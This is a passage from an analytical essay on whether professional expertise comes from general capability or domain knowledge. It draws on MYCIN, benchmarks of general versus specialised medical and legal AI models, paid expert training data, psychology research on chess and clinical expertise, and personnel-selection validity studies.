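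MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections using several hundred if-then rules. Under one rule, if an organism was gram-positive, round and grew in chains, there was suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.7, that it was a streptococcus. The program worked backwards from the question of what to treat. It found the rules that could answer that question, then looked for the laboratory results those rules needed and prompted the doctor for any that were missing. In a blinded evaluation on ten meningitis cases in 1979, outside specialists rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford faculty members.

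The team then took out the medical rules and kept the reasoning program, which they called EMYCIN, for "empty MYCIN". It couldn't diagnose anything on its own, but it could interpret breathing tests once it was given rules about lung function. This seemed to vindicate Feigenbaum, because the reasoning had stayed the same and the expertise came from the added rules. EMYCIN's reasoning was very simple, though, compared with a modern language model's. The experiment showed that a weak general reasoner needs domain knowledge for almost everything, and it didn't test how far a strong one could get with less.

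Hospitals never used MYCIN routinely. Extracting rules from specialists was slow and expensive, and engineers had to maintain every rule by hand. Language models learned much of the same medicine from text without anyone writing rules for it, which is the bitter lesson in its original form. Sutton's argument is about how a system should acquire knowledge. It doesn't show that domain knowledge is unnecessary, since the models still had to learn pharmacology from journals.

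### Specialised models that also learn

The lesson applies less obviously to a product such as MedGemma. Its developers trained a network on medical examples rather than writing medical rules, and they used much the same methods that produced the underlying general model. If MedGemma does worse than a frontier model, both are still learning systems, and Sutton's essay gives no direct reason to expect one to beat the other.

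Extending the lesson requires another premise. It would be weak to argue that selecting data by profession is itself a way of building in human knowledge, because developers of general models also select their data. A better premise is that a company that sells to every profession can usually afford more computation than a medical vendor, because it can spread the cost of training over far more customers. That seems roughly right, but it is a claim about markets, and a rich enough medical vendor would be an exception.

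Balch, Shickel and Loftus applied the lesson to surgery in a 2026 paper, *The Bitter Lesson and its Implications for Surgical Artificial Intelligence*. According to an AI-written summary, Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *Stop Hand-Crafting the Future*, they argue that larger general models will overtake most surgical AI, which relies on a few hospitals' records, variables picked by experts and one narrow outcome. They advise academic surgeons to work on benchmarks, validation and safe use in clinics instead of building surgical language models.

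This criticism mixes two objections. Sutton himself objects to variables that experts picked, and the history of surgical video supports him. Networks that learned from the raw footage replaced programs that measured features such as smoothness of motion. The objection to small datasets is a separate one, because a model trained on one hospital's records may fail elsewhere even if its designers built in very little human knowledge. The remedy is data from more hospitals, which a specialised developer could in principle collect.

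### Larger models and public text

Perhaps larger models learn more from the same domain text. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI provided some general support for this in 2020, when they found that larger language models needed less text to reach a given accuracy at predicting the next word. A large general model might therefore learn more medicine from one pass over the public literature than a small medical model learns from several.

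However, size does not make up for missing data. Patient records let the small hospital model of Jiang and colleagues beat far larger general models. Surgical data is also scarce, because hospitals seldom share operating-room video and labelling it takes expert time. *How to "train" a surgeon?* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on images from seven kinds of operation. The best model at recognising instruments scored 26.1% on a measure that counts rare and common instruments equally, compared with 13.5% for always guessing the most common answer. The best model at naming the stage of the operation scored 24.8%, below the 29.9% for always guessing the most common stage.

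Larger models did better on some of these tasks but not on others. In the InternVL2.5 family, the instrument score rose from 10.4% at 8 billion parameters to 22.6% at 78 billion, while accuracy on stages barely changed (23.8% and 24.1%). The models also graded whether surgeons removing a gallbladder had exposed the anatomy safely before cutting. The smallest InternVL2.5 model agreed with the human grades 71.2% of the time, but only by giving the most common grade in every case, so it could not tell a safe dissection from a dangerous one. Medical training didn't help much either. MedGemma did worse than plain Gemma 3 of the same size on instruments and stages, but better on actions.

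The proprietary models in the study were small (GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5), so frontier models may well do better. Still, in *A Comparative Study in Surgical AI*, Skobelev, Fithian and colleagues (2026) also found that larger models and longer training brought diminishing gains in detecting neurosurgical instruments. They doubt that a shortage of labelled data is the only obstacle, though it is probably a large one. In *Specialized foundation models for intelligent operating rooms*, ORQA, a model trained on surgical data from several hospitals, beat ChatGPT and other general models by a wide margin.

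Another possibility is that the general model has already been trained on nearly everything a profession has published, so a specialised developer who trains on the same articles adds little. This fits the same-base tests, in which further training seemed to help mainly when the material was new to the model. It also fits *TC3-VLM*, a paper on battlefield medicine, in which general models tended to default to civilian standards of care. After training on the field's own material, a model with 7 billion parameters performed about as well as a newer general model with 72 billion.

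However, public text cannot explain the speed of the change. Plain models gained 30 points on Harvey's test, yet the published law was much the same in 2025 as in 2024, so most of the gain did not come from new public cases and statutes.

### Older base models

A specialised product may lose to a general model because its own base model is older. Balch and colleagues reportedly take this view of OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI and DoxGPT. They say such products are often fine-tuned from large general models and seldom stay ahead of the best frontier models for long, and they expect any advantage from exclusive access to medical literature to be temporary. Vendors rarely disclose their base models, so outsiders can't easily check this explanation. It does fit Harvey, whose scores rose after it adopted newer models from several developers.

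This explanation accounts for the gap between two products at a given time, but not for why the newer base model is better at medicine or law, so it has to be combined with one of the other explanations. A vendor can also close such a gap by changing its model supplier, so the gap is poor evidence about the nature of expertise.

### Bought expertise

Frontier developers also pay many professionals to produce training data. If this data explains the improvement, general models have caught up by specializing in many fields at once.

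The best description of the work is Josh Dzieza's 2026 report for The Verge and New York Magazine, which appeared in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Dzieza explains that developers had worried about a plateau, because chatbots had become good at sounding clever without becoming reliable. Software was the exception, since a computer can check whether code runs, which lets a model improve by trial and error. No comparable check exists for a financial analysis, so developers have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what counts as good work. On one project, several hundred people wrote questions a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and detailed criteria for judging answers. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

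Mercor, the company that ran the project, has had OpenAI and Anthropic as customers. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor paid experts about $2 million a day, at an average of $86 an hour, and was recruiting investment bankers, private equity analysts and legal experts. Their tasks included judging how well an AI system wrote a financial memo or drafted a legal brief. By August, Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). If the average rate had not changed, that would buy about 46,500 hours of work a day, as much as 5,800 people working full time. Not all the contractors are professionals, since some of Mercor's advertisements offered bilingual workers $10 an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of offers of up to $400 an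 hour for a civil rights attorney, and adds that doctors also sell their expertise to AI developers.

Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher and the founder of DeepLearning.AI, thinks outsiders underestimate how piecemeal this process is. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, he grants that language models are far more general than earlier AI because they are trained on the public web. But developers have already used nearly all the open web. To make a model sensible about a niche of healthcare or finance, they may have to find or generate relevant data, then clean, deduplicate and paraphrase it. To teach it to use a web browser, they build simulated environments where it practises a narrow set of tasks. People generalise more widely from far less text and practice. Ng still expects rapid progress, partly because the models do generalise somewhat.

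Like Feigenbaum's engineers, frontier developers pay specialists to write down what good practice consists of, which is ironic for admirers of Sutton. But MYCIN reasoned with the experts' rules, whereas developers now use rubrics only to score a model's attempts, and the model learns for itself how to score higher. More generally, as Econlib describes it, human insight has moved from encoding intelligence directly to steering systems that learn.

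The spending shows that developers believe professional data works, but not how many points the data added on legal or medical tests, which developers don't publish. Bought data is also a poor explanation for the earliest wins by general models, because GPT-4 outscored BloombergGPT in 2023, the year Mercor's founders started it as an ordinary recruitment platform. The purchases are a much more plausible explanation for the gains since 2024, when developers were already running short of new public text.

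### A profession for which nobody bought data

The explanations overlap, and all four could be partly true. They do make different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models extract more | Given the same domain text, a larger model learns more of the profession from it | Similar results at every size |
| Public text is already in the training data | Further training helps only with private or rare material | A large gain from articles the base model had already seen |
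| Products use older base models | The gap closes when the vendor adopts the current base | The product still loses to its own base model |
| Developers buy professional data | Models improve faster in professions that developers paid for | Equal progress in professions they ignored |

The last row matters most for the thesis. If models improve just as fast at work for which nobody bought data, general capability probably explains much of their progress. If they stall on that work, a good part of what looks like general capability is really expertise learned from purchased data.

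For *A benchmark map of the US economy*, Mercor matched 29 benchmarks to the 923 occupations on a US government list and found that only 208 had even one task with five or more test questions. Lawyers' tasks were heavily covered, but those of legal secretaries and court clerks barely were, although AI could affect all three jobs to a similar degree. A researcher could test whether bought data or size better explains models' gains by writing private tests for lawyers and court clerks and giving both to several generations of models. If scores rose by 30 points on the lawyers' test and by 5 on the clerks', the result would favour bought data.

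It would not be conclusive, because court clerks' routines are also less likely to be on the public web. A better comparison would be between two professions with equally large public literatures, only one of which has attracted buyers for its data. Archivists might be the profession without buyers, since they publish a good deal and their total wage bill is small. Even then, training on lawyers' data could make a model better at handling documents in general, and so better at archival work. Mercor's map can only be used to find candidates, because it counts tests rather than purchases, and the company has an interest in showing that more professions need data.

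### Learning from experience

Sutton does not regard today's language models as the winners his essay predicted. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver argued that the best human data in fields such as mathematics and coding was nearly used up, and that further progress would come from systems that learn from the consequences of their own actions. Their example was AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started from about 100,000 human proofs and produced about 100 million more by practising against a proof checker. Later that year, Sutton suggested to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models could themselves become a case of the bitter lesson, with systems that learn from experience overtaking those that depend on human text. If he is right, general and specialised models are both interim solutions, because both mostly learn what people have already worked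 out.

For most professional work, the difficulty is getting quick, clear feedback. A proof checker responds almost at once, but a doctor who prescribes an anticoagulant may wait years to see whether the patient has a stroke. If the patient doesn't, nobody can tell whether the drug prevented one. Rubrics avoid the delay by letting a model practise on thousands of cases with an immediate mark for each. But the marks are based on what experts could write down about good work, and may miss things they do well but can't explain. A system that learned from patients' outcomes could in principle pick up some of those things and correct a few of the experts' mistakes.

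## What does research on human experts say expertise is made of?

Experts often can't explain what makes them good, so psychologists have tried to find out by experiment. They started with chess, where results clearly show who is better. In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how masters and weaker players chose a move. He found that masters considered about as many moves as the others and looked no further ahead, but the first moves they thought of were better. After looking at a board for five seconds, masters could also put about 23 of its 25 pieces back in the right places from memory.

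### Chess and chunks

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a strong club player and a beginner. The master correctly replaced about 16 pieces from positions in the middle of real games, the club player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon put the pieces on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. If the master simply had a better memory, he should have recalled more pieces than the others on the random boards too.

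Chase and Simon explained this by proposing that players remember chunks, familiar groups of pieces that each take up only one place in short-term memory. Anyone can hold only a handful of items in mind. A player who remembers five chunks of four pieces can put 20 pieces back on the board, while one who remembers each piece separately can put back only five. To find the chunks, Chase and Simon timed the players as they rebuilt each position and treated a pause of two seconds or more as a boundary between chunks. More than three-quarters of the master's chunks were of three common types: chains of pawns, castled kings and clusters of pieces of one colour.

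The results only partly fit the theory. In the middle-game positions, the master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4, as expected. But the master also remembered more chunks (7.7 against 5.3), though the theory predicted the same number for both. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might have grouped chunks into larger patterns, or worked out some of the missing pieces from what he knew of chess.

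The random boards are also a less reliable control than they seemed, because experts tend to remember even scrambled material better. *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) pooled 28 samples from chess, music, programming and other fields. Expertise correlated 0.41 with memory for scrambled material, or 0.29 after a correction for unpublished results. Sala and Gobet think experts notice more of the few familiar patterns that occur in scrambled material by chance. This is plausible, but slightly better general memory among experts would produce a similar correlation.

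These experiments also don't show how someone becomes a master. *Checking the academic selection argument* (Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues, 2017) found that chess players outperform non-players on cognitive skills related to intelligence. General capability may therefore help people learn the patterns, even if performance then depends mostly on the patterns. The patterns are domain knowledge, but they fit awkwardly into the thesis that expertise is general capability plus domain knowledge, because a newcomer who owned every chess book would not be able to recognise them in five seconds.

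### The same reasoning, with better hypotheses

In the 1970s, medical researchers hoped to find a general skill of clinical reasoning they could teach students. At Michigan State University, Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka watched doctors and students examine simulated patients while thinking aloud. A group at McMaster University in Canada showed people videos of their own consultations and asked what they had been thinking.

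*Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005) recounts that both research groups found doctors and students reasoned in much the same way. Within minutes, they thought of several possible diagnoses, then looked for information that would confirm or rule them out. Experts thought of better diagnoses, much as de Groot's masters thought of better moves, but they did not think of more diagnoses or think of them faster. The accuracy of these early hypotheses strongly predicted the final diagnosis.

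The McMaster researchers also followed 22 students from before their hospital training until their first year after graduation. In *Clinical problem‐solving by medical students*, Neufeld, Norman and colleagues (1981) report that most measures of how people reasoned were unrelated to their level of training. Only one measure, which scored the content of the hypotheses, rose with both training and results.

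Stronger evidence against a general skill came from a second finding, that success on one case barely predicted success on another, with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. A correlation of 0.2 means performance on one case accounts for only 4% of the variation in performance on the other. Researchers call this content specificity or case specificity. They reasoned that if a general skill determined who did well, a doctor who solved one case should usually solve the next. Schmidt and Mamede (2020), in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, add that correlations were low even between cases from the same specialty. They conclude that there are no general reasoning skills to teach, and report that courses on reasoning and cognitive bias have had little or no effect on trainees' diagnoses.

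This conclusion may be right about teaching, but it doesn't show that general capability is unimportant. Everyone in these studies had already got into medical school, so they probably differed much less in general capability than the public does. If experts and students reason in the same way, experience doesn't change the process much, but both groups may still need to be good at reasoning.

### How much can one case show?

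A low correlation can also mean that a single case is a poor test. Kreiter and Bergus (2007), in *Case Specificity*, ask whether the phenomenon is real or an artefact of measurement. Random error in the scores lowers the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of case A × reliability of case B)

Reliability here means how closely a doctor's scores would agree if the doctor could take the same case twice without remembering it. If two cases each had a reliability of 0.4, a true correlation of 0.5 between them would appear as 0.2.

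A second formula shows what happens when examiners average a doctor's scores over n cases that correlate r with one another:

reliability of the average = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between cases is 0.2, an examiner learns very little from one case, but the average of 16 cases has a reliability of 0.8, which is good enough for an important exam. A real intensive care exam with two cases had a reliability of 0.42 and would need 11 cases to reach 0.8, according to *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine*. That implies a correlation of about 0.27 between cases, which is within the range researchers found in the 1970s. So some doctors could be consistently better than others, even with the low correlations that seemed to rule out a general skill. The average can't show whether those doctors reason better or just know more medicine.

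Later data raised doubts about whether the case was the right unit. Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006), in *How specific is case specificity?*, analysed the exams of 6,342 graduating medical students in Canada. Each exam had about 35 written cases. About 80% of the error variance came from differences between questions about the same case. A student who ordered the right test might easily choose the wrong treatment for the same patient. Some of this variation is probably luck, and some may come from knowledge that is more specific than a case.

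Some skills do seem to carry over. *The impact of case specificity and generalisable skills on clinical performance* (2008) examined how 350 third-year students performed on five cases and attributed half of the explained variance to skills that carried across them. These skills were history taking, physical examination and communication. They were unrelated to one another in the statistical model that fitted best, so they look more like separate pieces of procedural knowledge than one general ability.

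Experienced professionals still perform unevenly. *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians* found that practising anaesthetists' performance in realistic simulated emergencies depended heavily on the scenario.

### How doctors organise what they know

If experts and students reason alike, the difference must lie largely in what they know or how they have organised it. Schmidt, Norman and Boshuizen (1990) proposed in *A Cognitive Perspective on Medical Expertise* that doctors develop several kinds of knowledge in turn as they gain experience. Students first learn long chains of cause and effect. As they apply these to real patients, they encapsulate them, so that a single concept stands for many steps.

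Schmidt and Boshuizen (1993), in *On Acquiring Expertise in Medicine*, describe an experiment in which students and doctors explained a case of bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining or valves. Fourth-year students tried to explain almost every symptom, often at the level of basic physiology. Specialists in internal medicine never mentioned bacteria entering the blood or settling on a valve. They used a few broad concepts, such as sepsis, which cover most of those steps.

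The students also remembered more of the case than the specialists did, the reverse of the result in chess. Norman's explanation is that a chess player has to keep track of every piece, whereas a doctor gains little from remembering every detail about a patient.

Experts mentioned less biology while diagnosing, but they don't seem to have forgotten it. Boshuizen and Schmidt asked 20 people at different levels to think aloud about a patient with pancreatitis and then explain the underlying biology. Among experts, 56.2% of the material in the two accounts overlapped, compared with 14.9% among novices, so what experts said while diagnosing was more closely connected to the biology. Experts also seem able to unpack this knowledge when they need it. Norman reports that on very difficult kidney cases, kidney specialists used far more basic science than novices and were much more successful.

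As doctors see more patients, they build illness scripts, mental stories of how a disease typically unfolds. A script contains little about mechanisms but a lot about who gets the disease, in what circumstances, and what the doctor is likely to see. Doctors also remember particular patients, and these memories can influence a diagnosis without the doctor noticing. In one experiment that Norman describes, trainee doctors practised reading heart tracings. Half of them saw a certain kind of heart attack in a 55-year-old banker. When they later saw a tracing with a different problem, also from a 55-year-old banker, their accuracy fell from 46% to 23%, even though the patient's age and job had no bearing on the diagnosis.

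Norman concludes that experts have all these kinds of knowledge and use different ones for different problems. This partly supports the thesis, because knowledge explains far more of the difference between experts and students than any special way of thinking does. But only part of this knowledge is domain knowledge in the sense of facts that someone can write down. Doctors can learn the causal chains and a rough version of the scripts from a textbook, but they learn the rest from seeing patients.

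An AI system may not need to organise its knowledge the way human experts do. Chunks and encapsulated concepts partly compensate for the limits of human memory. A model that can process a whole patient record and work through a long causal chain in seconds has less need for these shortcuts. Research on human experts is therefore a better guide to what knowledge a system needs than to how it must reason.

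### Practice and feedback

The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that experts acquire their abilities mainly through deliberate practice, which is repeated work on tasks designed to improve particular weaknesses, with feedback. In a 1993 study, he and two colleagues found that the best violin students at a Berlin academy had practised alone for about 10,000 hours by the age of 20, considerably more than less accomplished students had. If Ericsson was right, general capability and written knowledge would not take anyone very far without years of such practice.

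Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald tested the claim in a 2014 meta-analysis of 88 studies. Deliberate practice explained 26% of the differences in performance in games, 21% in music and 18% in sports, but only 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. There were few studies of professions, and it is much harder to measure how well someone does a job than how well they play chess, so the last figure is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that professionals get better through practice. Ericsson also objected that many of the studies had counted activities that were not deliberate practice.

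Even in chess, practice leaves much of the difference in skill between players unexplained. Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli found that one player needed about 3,000 hours of practice to become a master, while another needed more than 23,000. General capability and the age at which the players started might each explain some of this difference. A separate, large body of research examines how well tests of general ability predict performance at work.

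Professionals may also get too little feedback for practice to teach them much. *Assessment in the context of problem-based learning* (van der Vleuten and Schuwirth, 2019) cites research that describes medicine as "a relatively poor feedback environment" compared with other high-performance fields.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein turned this into a general rule in 2009. Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement, while Klein admired the intuitions of firefighters, but they agreed that experts' intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions when they sense that a baby has an infection before the blood test shows it. Stock pickers and long-range political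 forecasters don't meet both, however experienced or confident they are.

### Where text should be enough, and where it shouldn't

These findings suggest that a language model should have good scripts for conditions that people write about often, because it is trained on far more written cases than any doctor will ever see. It should do worse where people seldom write about cases or record their outcomes, and where the skill depends on seeing something. Because knowledge is so specific, the model's performance should also vary from case to case.

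The most useful test so far is *MEDSYN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used complicated cases from medical journals, mostly the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models first had to list possible diagnoses and then, in a separate task, choose the right one from several similar options. Two senior physicians did both tasks for the 398 English cases. Chen and colleagues also replaced the scans, laboratory results and other test images with experts' written descriptions, to see how much the models had been missing. All figures are percentages of English cases.

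| | Right diagnosis on the list | Right final choice, using images | Right final choice, using written findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior physicians | 77.1 | 72.1 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.6 | 60.5 | 75.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.2 | 64.1 | 75.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.9 | 64.6 | – |

The first column supports the prediction that models do well where written cases are plentiful. The patients were unusual, but the models were still better than senior physicians at suggesting the right disease. However, some of the cases may have been in the models' training data, and GPT-5 graded the lists of suggested diseases, which might have favoured its successor, GPT-5.2.

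On 54 Chinese cases, GPT-5.2 had the right diagnosis on its list only 66.0% of the time. Models were probably trained on fewer Chinese case reports, but these cases came from another journal and may have been harder. Similarly, in law, Matthew Dahl and colleagues found in 2024 that language models made up less about US Supreme Court cases than about lower-court cases, which people discuss much less. The models they tested are now very old, so this is evidence about the pattern, not about current error rates. General models also tend to fall back on civilian standards when asked about battlefield medicine, which fits the same pattern.

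The results also supported the prediction about perception. Written findings raised the final score by about 11 points for o3 and 15 for GPT-5.2, putting both above the physicians' score with images. The comparison with physicians isn't fair, because experts had already done part of the work by interpreting the images. But the gains suggest that in many cases these models had enough knowledge to choose correctly but failed to get the necessary information from the images. The poor results on surgical images also suggest a weakness in perception. Newer models may have closed some of the gap.

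The second column is harder to explain from research on people. In the studies of the 1970s, someone who thought of the right diagnosis early usually reached it in the end. The physicians in MEDSYN showed this pattern, with five points between their two scores, but GPT-5.2's score dropped 28 points. Thinking of the right disease and recognising it among close alternatives seem to be more separate abilities in models than in doctors. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the wrong options may have been especially hard for models. GPT-5 generated them, and Chen and colleagues then revised them to remove shortcuts that models could use.

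### Altered cases

The banker experiment also suggests that a model that has learned from huge numbers of past cases may be misled by a new one that resembles them but differs in some way that matters. In 2025, Suhana Bedi and colleagues at Stanford tested this on medical exam questions by replacing the correct answer with "none of the other answers". A model that reasoned through the medicine should have rejected the remaining options and chosen the new one. Accuracy fell for all six models, by about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 38 for Llama 3.3. It fell least for the two models trained to reason at length before answering. The altered questions would probably be harder for people as well, so memorised patterns may not explain the whole drop.

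Another 2025 study, by Jonathan Kim and colleagues, did compare models with physicians. They wrote medical questions in which the familiar answer was wrong, and the models, including some of the best reasoning models of the time, did worse than the physicians. Both results fit the prediction. But reasoning models held up better in Bedi's test, so this weakness may shrink as general capability improves, which would favour the thesis.

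Chen and colleagues also tested how models weigh written evidence against images. When they removed the patient's history and examination findings from the cases, three small models became more accurate at choosing the final diagnosis. Chen and colleagues think the models had relied too heavily on text that fitted several diseases and too little on the images. None of the three was a frontier model, so the result may not apply to the best systems.

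Law has fewer tests of this kind. In 2025, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had already used with US federal judges and law students. They varied whether the precedent favoured the defendant and whether the defendant was sympathetic. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as the students had. The judges were swayed by sympathy and not by precedent. Many people think judges should ignore sympathy, so the result doesn't show that the model failed. But it had learned the law as students do, without whatever the judges had picked up on the bench.

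### Unrecorded outcomes and uneven results

Researchers have tested the prediction about outcomes less directly. Most American civil lawsuits settle, often on confidential terms, so a model trained on thousands of judgments may still be poor at estimating what a typical claim is worth. In medicine, Jiang and colleagues' hospital model successfully predicted readmissions. This fits the prediction, since its training records showed which patients came back, though the records also contained much other information. Kahneman and Klein's conditions add a complication, because a model trained on experts' writing will also learn the confident opinions of experts who never found out whether they were right.

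It is unclear whether models are uneven in the way doctors are. On Harvey's test of legal agents, the best plain model met about 83% of the criteria, yet few systems completed whole matters. Models may handle some matters well and others badly, but random slips would produce much the same result. A system with an independent 83% chance of meeting each of 14 criteria would meet all 14 only about 7% of the time.

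Researchers could settle this much more easily with AI than with people, because a doctor who sees the same case twice remembers it, whereas a model can attempt a case 50 times with no memory of earlier attempts. If the model solved some cases nearly every time and others almost never, the unevenness would be real. If it solved most cases about half the time, much of the apparent specificity would be noise. Running the model several times and taking the most common answer would then help, as long as its wrong answers varied between attempts.

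## Does general mental ability or job knowledge better predict how professionals perform?

Hiring researchers have data on far more people, in a much wider range of jobs, than most researchers who study chess players or doctors. They also measure close counterparts to both parts of the thesis. General mental ability, which they usually test with verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning problems, is the human version of general capability. Job knowledge, which they test with questions about the work itself, is mostly domain knowledge, though the questions may also cover procedure.

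### Validity coefficients and their corrections

Suppose a hiring test has a validity coefficient of 0.3. On average, someone who scores one standard deviation above the mean (better than about 84% of test takers) will perform 0.3 standard deviations above the mean in the job. Squaring the coefficient gives the share of the differences in performance that the test accounts for, here 9%.

Raw coefficients are usually too low, for two reasons. The first is that "performance" normally means a supervisor's rating, and supervisors disagree. Unreliable ratings lower the correlation, just as unreliable scores on clinical cases do, so researchers divide the observed validity by the square root of the ratings' reliability. This reliability is the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same workers, usually estimated at 0.52 or 0.60. The psychologists Kevin Murphy and Richard DeShon objected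 in 2000 that two supervisors who disagree may each have seen something real. If so, treating all their disagreement as error makes the corrected figure too high.

The other reason is range restriction. A company that hires only people with high test scores never finds out how the low scorers would have done, and within the narrow band it hired, the test predicts less than it would among all applicants. Let r be the validity among the people hired, and let U be the standard deviation of test scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired. Then

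validity among applicants = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

If a company hires the top half of its applicants on the test alone, U is about 1.67.

Nearly half of the field's best-known validity figure comes from the two corrections. In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised 85 years of hiring research and gave general mental ability a validity of 0.51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, trace this figure to Hunter's analysis of several hundred studies by the US Employment Service. The average correlation in those studies was 0.28. Dividing by √0.60 raises it to 0.36, and applying the range restriction formula with Hunter's U of 1.5 raises it to about 0.50 (Hunter's own calculation gave 0.51).

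### Hunter's path model

Hunter's explanation of why ability predicts performance is the closest human analogue of the thesis. In papers from 1983 and 1986, he used path analysis, which fits a diagram of arrows to a set of correlations. Each arrow stands for an effect of one variable on another. His main measure of performance was the work sample, a standard task that an examiner scores as the worker does it.

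In civilian jobs, ability correlated 0.80 with job knowledge, and job knowledge correlated 0.80 with performance. If able people performed better only because they had learned more about the job, ability would correlate 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 with performance. Hunter reported 0.75, which leaves room for a direct path:

direct path from ability = (0.75 − 0.80 × 0.80) / (1 − 0.80²) = 0.31

The same method gives a path coefficient of 0.56 from job knowledge to performance. Ability therefore affected performance largely through knowledge, and Hunter thought the direct path from ability to performance reflected the reasoning and problem solving that everyday work requires. Ability and knowledge together accounted for about two-thirds of the differences in performance, which would make the weak form of the thesis true.

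Other studies broadly agree that ability leads to job knowledge, which in turn leads to performance. *Impact of Job Experience and Ability on Job Knowledge, Work Sample Performance* (Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge, 1986) added experience to the model, using four samples totaling 1,474 people, and again found that job knowledge had the strongest effect on work sample performance. In *The Impact of Job Knowledge in the Cognitive Ability-Performance Relationship*, 200 undergraduates took an ability test and a knowledge test before running a simulated truck-dispatching office. Knowledge predicted their results better than ability did, and ability seemed to improve results through knowledge.

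These results don't prove that the arrows are causes, because path analysis only estimates the size of the arrows a researcher has drawn, and other diagrams can fit the same correlations. People who do a job well may get more varied assignments and learn more from them, in which case performance causes knowledge. Conscientious people may also study harder and work more carefully, which would make knowledge look more useful than it is. Murphy (1989) argued that ability matters most when a worker is new or the duties change, and that personality and motivation matter more in settled periods, so one set of arrows can't describe a whole career. The evidence has gone against him. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019), in *Domain-General Models of Expertise*, conclude that ability still predicts job performance after extensive experience, and in data on about 10,000 people in 31 American military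 occupations, its effect hardly changes as experience grows.

The strength of these relationships is also doubtful. In *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, Cucina and Hayes used Hunter's data to calculate an average correlation of 0.50 between ability and job knowledge across 11 studies. Both defend ability testing, so they had no motive to understate the correlation. Much of the gap between their 0.50 and Hunter's 0.80 probably comes from statistical corrections and from Hunter's separate treatment of civilian jobs.

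### The 2022 revision

Sackett and colleagues accept the formula for range restriction but think Hunter and many others misapplied it. In most of the reviews they checked, about three-quarters or more of the studies had tested people who already held the job. Employers had hired these people by some other method, perhaps an interview, and different hiring methods correlate with each other at about 0.50 at most. An employer who takes the best 30% of applicants on a measure that correlates 0.50 with ability narrows the spread of ability by only a tenth, which makes U about 1.1. To get Hunter's 1.5, employers would have needed a measure that correlated at least 0.80 with the ability test. Hunter had no data on applicants, so he used a pool of workers from many different jobs instead. In 264 later studies of the same test, U was 1.06.

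Sackett and colleagues dropped the corrections they couldn't justify and brought in newer data.

| Predictor | Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | Sackett and colleagues (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample tests | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

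Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that the best predictors are now the ones designed for a particular job, such as structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, often about how they handled a past situation at work. But the estimates for knowledge and ability come from different studies with different workers, and knowledge tests make sense only for candidates who have already trained. Validity also varies a lot around the averages. For ability tests, Sackett and colleagues expect it to be below 0.13 in about one setting in ten.

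Cucina and Hayes warn that an employer who switches to job knowledge tests is testing general mental ability without realising it. But the older review behind the 0.40 figure suggests that these tests don't measure only ability. Its 59 studies of tests written for the job in question had an average raw validity of 0.31, while all 164 studies, including some that tested irrelevant knowledge, averaged 0.22. If every study counted equally, the other 105 averaged about 0.17. The relevance of the knowledge evidently matters, though badly matched tests may also have been worse tests.

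General mental ability predicts job performance even less well in recent data. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found a correlation between ability and performance of 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after.

### What the defenders of ability say

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, dispute the case against correcting studies of current employees. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* argues that many of those employees may well have taken an ability test to get the job, and quotes a 2010 article, which Sackett co-wrote, that called cognitive ability "the workhorse of employee selection." That is a fair point about hiring in general, but a weaker one about the Employment Service studies, where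 the employers never saw the scores. The correction may also make little difference, since Sackett and colleagues calculate that correcting for even strong selection on a measure that correlates 0.50 with ability would raise their estimate from 0.31 to no more than 0.34. Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, objects from the opposite side, calling it dubious to use corrected validities for selection at all.

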